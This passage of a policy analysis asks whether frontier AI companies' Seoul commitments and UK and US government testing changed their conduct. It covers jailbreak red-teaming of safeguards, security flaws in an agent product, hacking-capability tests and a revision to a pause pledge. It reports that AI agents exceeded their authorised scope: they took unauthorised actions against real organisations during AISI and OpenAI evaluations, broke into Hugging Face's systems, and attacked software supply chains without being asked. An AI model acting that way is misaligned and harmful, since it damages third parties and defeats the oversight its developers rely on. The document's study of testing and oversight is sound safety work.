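None of the studies scored companies before they made their promises. OpenAI would have got the same 83% whether it adopted all the practices it got credit for by June 2023, a month before its commitments to the White House, or afterwards. Comparing editions of the AI Safety Index doesn't solve this problem, because they all scored companies after the Seoul summit.

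Researchers could still construct a rough baseline by scoring the documents companies had published by June 2023 on the same 30 questions, or by scoring what the Seoul signatories had published about severe risks by April 2024. Comparing the baseline with later scores would show how much had changed and which companies had the least left to do when they signed, but it would not prove that the promises caused the change.

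## What government testing has changed in particular models

The effect of a test on a model is easier to trace than the effect of a promise on a company, because if an institute reports a fault and the developer repairs it the next day, the report very probably caused the repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several repairs after government tests, mostly to the safeguards and software around a model. There is far less evidence that a government test has changed whether or when a company released a model.

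### The joint tests of 2024

In autumn 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK's AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore act on the results before release, whereas the Network's first joint exercise, that same autumn, used a model that Meta had already released.

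US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the Sonnet test in detail. It covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Before running the full set, staff tried the model on practice tasks, read its attempts and fixed anything in the set-up that might have held it back. The British team used hacking tasks it had developed privately as well as public ones, a useful precaution because a model may have seen public tasks during training.

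The American biology test used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level experts had also answered. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat both the experts and the older models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

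The institutes had what they called a "limited period of access" to Sonnet, but did not say how long it lasted. They expected users to get more out of the model, and further past its safeguards, than they had. They also spent much less on the tasks than paying people to do them would have cost, so the model might have done better with a larger budget.

Anthropic received the initial findings before the launch, early enough that it could in principle have postponed it. But the institutes warned against reading their results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release", which left that judgement entirely to Anthropic. The institutes published the full report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

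OpenAI (2024) stated in the system card for o1, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, that its own rules allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once protections were in place. A government finding could therefore affect the release only if OpenAI considered it when scoring the model. Neither company is known to have changed or delayed its launch because of the joint tests.

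### Faults that companies repaired in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and the American institute, by then called CAISI. The two accounts contain most of the public evidence that government testers have changed anything.

| Tester | What it tested | Faults reported | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | 2 | Within one business day |
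| AISI | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen reports | Not published |
| CAISI and AISI | Anthropic's system for blocking misuse | Five kinds, with no total | Not published |

The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in it. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

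CAISI's report almost certainly caused this repair. OpenAI had done its own security testing without fixing the two flaws, and it acted as soon as it heard about them. That speed also suggests that OpenAI would have made the same repair whoever had reported the flaws, so CAISI's contribution was finding them. CAISI appears to have found them after the product launched in July. Its early access had helped the team understand how the system worked, but didn't protect the first users from the flaws.

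AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and depended on much deeper access. From May to August 2025, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, AISI's testers attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. They could use unreleased prototypes and versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and they could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again.

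AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports in this way. OpenAI responded to some by changing its product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also further trained some of its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. OpenAI didn't publish the outcome of each report, so outsiders can't tell how many faults remained when GPT-5 came out.

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, which is more informative than the number of reports. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Its attempts also triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. However, the testers had inside information and OpenAI had agreed not to ban them, so they may have found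 some faults that a real attacker would not have.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. The institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection and filtering to deal with others. One discovery led it to restructure the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. At the time of publication, Anthropic was still using another recent discovery to improve its defences.

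The restructuring is probably the largest documented change to come from a government test. It must have taken Anthropic more work than a patch, and it should stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the weakness remained.

### Who confirms the repairs

The two governments have added little detail to the companies' accounts. On 25 September 2025, NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts, as AISI had already done. The institutes would presumably have objected to a false account, so their endorsement is some evidence that the posts are accurate, but nobody outside the companies and the institutes has checked the fixes.

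The published cases are likely to be more favourable than the average, because both institutes and companies benefit from reporting successes. An institute can use them to justify its budget, and a company can use them to argue that voluntary cooperation works. Neither benefits from publicising a fault that the company refused to fix, and an institute that disclosed one might risk its future access to the company's models.

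The British figures for vulnerabilities found do not include how many were repaired. The AI Security Institute has written that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". Cavanaugh and Camilleri use the same phrase for its pre-deployment testing in general and attribute it to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The two totals probably overlap heavily with each other and include some faults from the companies' accounts, so adding the figures together would count some faults twice. In the annual report, DSIT's most senior official highlights achievements such as the number of models tested and growth to over 100 technical staff, which measure the institute's activity rather than what developers changed.

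Companies can't safely describe a flaw they haven't fixed, but they could publish how many reports they received from each institute, how many they had resolved and how long repairs usually took. These numbers wouldn't help an attacker, and readers could tell from them whether a repair time of one business day is typical.

Safeguards seem to have improved. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that one model had taken 40 times as much expert effort to break as another from six months earlier. Government testing probably contributed to this progress, though other testers did a great deal too. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards. Anthropic pays members of the public who report faults. It finds that they send many varied reports, while specialist teams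 can uncover subtler problems.

### Mythos Preview and the limits of a capability test

Testers who break a safeguard give the company something to repair, but those who measure a model's capabilities may find nothing that needs repair. A model that is very good at hacking is working as its developer intended, and the company has to decide who may use it and with what protections.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, were of this second sort. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude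 Opus 4.6, averaged 16 (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026)).

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI had limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expected a higher limit to produce better results.

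The Last Ones was also a fairly easy target, which AISI described as a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, so AISI needed harder tests.

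### GPT-6 Astra's skill and its conduct

The hardest of these tests is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

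| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These medians come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may be the time for a single fast run.

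Several features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. The models had their safeguards off, and no human or AI team was defending the network. AISI turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have made the models more effective. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack on a particular company's network is to succeed.

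The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked, tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI also found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This finding is closer to the faults of 2025, because a model that attacks targets outside its task is not working as intended. It is also harder to repair than a security flaw. OpenAI can block some harmful actions with classifiers, but it would probably have to train the model further to remove the tendency, then check that the training had worked. There is no public account of such a repair. OpenAI had released Astra before AISI published the finding.

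### Whether the results affected a release

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have based a release decision on AISI's results for these models. OpenAI concluded under its own framework that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and released it with restrictions. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* mentions independent tests in which the model exceeded its permitted scope. It isn't clear whether AISI's tests were among them. If they were, OpenAI knew of the problem and judged that it could release the model anyway.

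OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the British and American institutes in general terms with "concrete improvements in our systems". To show that a finding had affected a release, a company would need to give more detail, for example by stating in the system card what the institute found, when the company received the finding and what it did in response. Saying only that an institute tested the model usefully discloses that the company gave access, but doesn't establish that it considered the findings.

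No government institute's test is publicly known to have blocked a release. Tests could still have delayed one, since a company might quietly postpone a launch by a week to fix something a tester had found. The institutes also have no power to block a model, so one would expect no blocked releases even if companies took their advice seriously. Still, there is no publicly known case of a company giving up something as valuable as a launch because of a government finding. The documented repairs required much less of the companies and probably made their products more attractive to customers.

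Late access also limits what a test can change, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out about Mythos 5.1. AISI could still report faults after the launch, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but customers would already be using the model.

The clearest response to Zero Energy came from another part of the British government. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". He acknowledged that his advice was not new but said it had become more urgent. He also cautioned that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid detection by a capable security team. A bank or hospital can follow this advice whatever OpenAI does, so warning possible victims may be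 a more dependable way for AISI to reduce harm than persuading a developer to hold back a model.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the weights. The US institute assessed one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in 2026. AISI has also tested GLM-5.2, along with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Testers can take as long as they like and publish harsh findings without worrying that the developer will withdraw access. They can also repeat the test years later on exactly the same model.

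These evaluations are much less likely to change the model, however. Once people have copied the weights to their own computers, the developer can't recall them or make anyone install a repaired version. The developer can use the findings to improve its next model, but neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek is known to have done so. The evaluations are mainly useful to governments, and to businesses deciding whether to use a Chinese model.

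The findings also affect how useful the repairs to American models are. In the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by six to ten months. The institute found narrower gaps for the two Chinese models, although it compared them with frontier abilities only up to February 2026, before the jump with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stays small, an attacker blocked by Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards may be able to get similar help from a downloaded model within months. Better safeguards would then give defenders valuable but limited time to prepare.

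### When AISI's own test went wrong

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. Some of the AI agents being tested had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters (AISI's *Incident Report*). The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

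To its credit, AISI disclosed the incident within about a week, publishing an account of its own failure while companies were still its main source of models to test. It also paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most testing only around the start of October. For about two months, the institute could not run some of the tests that ministers might most have wanted, while developers were releasing several powerful models.

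Governments still have reason to test agents after this incident. The agents acted outside their task in only a small number of runs, and developers had similar accidents in their own evaluations that summer. If nobody tested agents under these conditions, customers might be the first to discover such behaviour. But the incident complicates the case for giving testers the deepest possible access. Turning off a model's safeguards and giving it realistic tools lets testers see the worst it can do, but also makes an escape from the test more harmful.

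Tighter controls make the tests less realistic. AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Agents confined to a simulated network like Zero Energy can't harm real people, but they also don't encounter the cloud services and neglected old systems that most organisations depend on.

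## Four sets of company decisions compared with the promises

Since March 2025, three signatories have made decisions closely related to their Seoul promises. Google released a leading model before reporting on the model's safety. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause. OpenAI halted some of its training and shelved a release. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. All three companies publicly explained their decisions, so outsiders can compare their conduct with their promises and their stated reasons.

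### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the company published no model card at the time. Three weeks later, Google published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". It published a longer report in late June.

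In Seoul, the signatories had promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations and, in clause VIII, to explain how, if at all, they involve governments and other outsiders in assessing risks. In April, Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and the company did not answer the question in its statement. Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

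The British government was slow to take a public position. On 7 July, asked in Parliament about Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. She added that AISI was discussing with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, how they were implementing their frameworks (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). The institute therefore plays some part in following up the Seoul promises, but in private.

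Volunteers for PauseAI emailed their representatives, and on 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from across the UK accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the test dates.

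Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul commitments. It also said that its models undergo checks by AISI and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

Whether Google broke its promise depends on which clause one applies. The companies set no deadline in Seoul for reporting on a new model and did not define "deploy". Clause I requires them to assess risks before deployment, but not to publish the assessment by then. A late model card is poor practice, particularly for a model that Google described as better than its competitors, but it is hard to call a clear breach. The parliamentarians had a better case under clause VIII. Because the clause includes the words "if at all", a company may report that no government tested its model, but it still has to address the question.

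The campaign probably got Google to fill part of that gap. The company had not answered Fortune's question in April, but it named AISI in its response to the letter. This was a small concession, and it met only part of the third demand because the statement gave no dates for the tests. Nobody could enforce the Seoul text, but it had some effect here. The parliamentarians could point to a specific clause that Google had agreed to, which made the question harder to ignore.

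Critics said at the time that Google had also broken its 2023 commitments to the White House and an international code of conduct from the same year. Because so many promises overlapped, the Seoul text may have been more convenient than essential to cite. It was convenient for British politicians because their own government had negotiated it.

Other signatories also disclosed little that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition of frontier AI partly supports this argument, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But companies can choose when their promises apply if they judge for themselves which models are at the frontier or which releases are experimental.

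### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This closely resembles the promise in clause IV of the Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold.

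Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It will still delay a model in some circumstances, but these depend on its rivals.

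The new rules on delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic could not keep such a model's risks below its threshold, clause IV would require it to stop in every situation in the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
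| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor goes ahead with weak protections | No commitment to delay; the company must explain its reasoning, and its board and an internal trust must approve if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |

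Clause IV contains no exception for the last situation, which matters most because that is when a company would be most tempted to continue.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

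Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some protections also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy institute RAND has said that security that could stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

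The central argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument is serious, but it leaves clause IV with little effect, because a frontier developer almost always has a competitor that it considers less careful. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Changing the policy beforehand was more honest than breaking it under pressure, but it means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge.

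The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. The uncertainty was mainly an obstacle to persuading others to act, rather than to limiting its own conduct.

It is unclear whether the revision breached the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they explain why, and Anthropic published a detailed explanation. Read literally, the text allows a company to give up even clause IV, the promise to stop. If that promise is too basic to change in this way, Anthropic remains a signatory to a commitment that it says in its own policy it can't make alone.

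Anthropic also added a requirement that it publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The company considered keeping the old structure and defining its future safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It had published three further revisions by 26 May, according to its list of versions. Before all of these changes, METR had counted six signatories, including Anthropic, with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

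### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release

During a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed the other work case by case.

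A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its coming model, Astra, reaching the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

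Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI stressed to reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

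OpenAI wrote that these measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring a model used about 20% as much computing power as running it. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, but the company judged its safeguards good enough for release. It reported that Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems in tests based on the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56% of them. AISI later found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier models did, which suggests that OpenAI's tests had missed something.

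OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again in September, after further incidents with its agents. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model so close to launch costs a company far more than correcting a model card. OpenAI reportedly made the decision after its own tests rather than an institute's.

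OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to what the companies promised in clause IV. The company had set a threshold in advance and found that a model might have reached it. It then held back some of the work, strengthened its protections and continued only after it judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it made all these judgements itself.

The threshold does not fully explain the slowdown. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical. The company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its agents caused serious trouble without any model rated Critical, so the framework alone would not have led the company to act in time. After the incident, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends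 beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

California sued OpenAI in November, after the slowdown. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic voluntarily committed to stronger independent assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, which requires independent auditors or evaluators.

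This is a much larger promise than clause VIII of the Seoul commitments. The evaluators could see how a company trains its models, monitors them and responds to warnings, as well as how the finished product behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same limit applies to an institute that receives a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

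On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

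These terms seem to have required some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval before it publishes.

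Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was a less independent choice. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

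OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

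Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

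The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers should at least learn what Apollo could not check.

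In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and thought the company might plausibly have met the terms of the White House Accord but had not kept Altman's earlier promise. That is a fair assessment. METR's access at Anthropic is close to an employee's, with some important exceptions, while OpenAI's evaluators have defined assignments and narrower access. Both companies still choose who evaluates them, and none of the evaluators they have named is a national institute.

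### Which statements mention the Seoul commitments

Although a company might act on a promise without mentioning it, if the Seoul commitments had strongly influenced these decisions, the companies would probably have cited them at least occasionally, since they would gain credit for keeping their word.

| Statement | Does it mention the Seoul commitments? | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's reply to the parliamentarians, August 2025 | Yes | Its testing and reporting processes, including tests by AISI |
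| Anthropic's policy and explanation, February 2026 | No | Competition, ambiguous tests, the political climate |
| OpenAI on Astra, 7 August 2026 | No | Its Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI on its training pauses, 18 August 2026 | No | The Hugging Face incident and its Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI on Astra's release, 1 September 2026 | No | Its Preparedness Framework and lessons from the incident |

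Google mentioned the commitments only after its critics did. OpenAI and Anthropic explained major changes to how they develop AI without mentioning the commitments. When they announced their embedded evaluators, both companies cited the White House Accord, and Anthropic also cited its September pledge.

Anthropic's omission is the most telling. In its 2025 statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments of more than 16 companies, described its Responsible Scaling Policy as its own version of them, and noted that its policy came first. When it withdrew the part of the policy that most resembled clause IV in 2026, it credited the policy with influencing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, but did not explain how the change fitted with what it had promised in Seoul.

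OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence, because a company may leave out a reason that is obvious, embarrassing or legally sensitive. OpenAI's three statements don't mention SB 53 either, although that law was already in force. That omission doesn't show that OpenAI's lawyers had ignored the law.

### Incidents and laws, or thresholds from Seoul

One explanation is that accidents, staff and laws prompted these decisions, and the summits had little effect on them. Another is that the Seoul commitments led companies to adopt thresholds, which they then acted on when a dangerous model appeared.

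The incident explains OpenAI's two-week pause well. The company stopped some of its work immediately after the breach, which makes other explanations less likely. It also changed the controls that had failed and named the incident as a cause. Incidents probably also contributed to the pledges on embedded evaluators, which came after both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. The two chief executives then signed their promise alongside the president in the White House Accord.

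The influence of law is harder to identify. SB 53 gave OpenAI another reason to follow its framework when Astra approached the Critical threshold. The lack of stronger law mattered more for Anthropic. It wanted governments to require protections from every developer, and when they did not, it concluded that it could no longer promise to stop alone. There is even less public evidence of staff influence. The closest is Anthropic's account, which says the company hoped that as it grew, its policy would make safeguards a requirement for launching models. The account describes how a written rule can support employees who take safety seriously, but it does not identify a decision they changed.

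Thresholds also mattered. OpenAI applied restrictions to Astra because the model might have reached a level it had defined in advance. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the safeguards it had planned for that risk. Without written thresholds, both companies might have acted later or done less.

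But both companies published their frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so neither got its thresholds from the summit. Their 2026 decisions are good evidence that a safety framework can affect what a company does, and almost no evidence that the summit caused that effect.

The summit could still have made these companies more reluctant to abandon their frameworks. OpenAI kept a demanding threshold until a model reached it, and a public promise to governments may have made the threshold harder to remove. But nothing in OpenAI's statements supports this, and Anthropic's revision is evidence against it. Anthropic weakened the equivalent part of its policy despite the Seoul promise, and apparently felt no need to address the conflict.

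The evidence would be better if a signatory that published its framework only after the summit, such as Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, delayed a valuable model because the model had reached one of the framework's thresholds.
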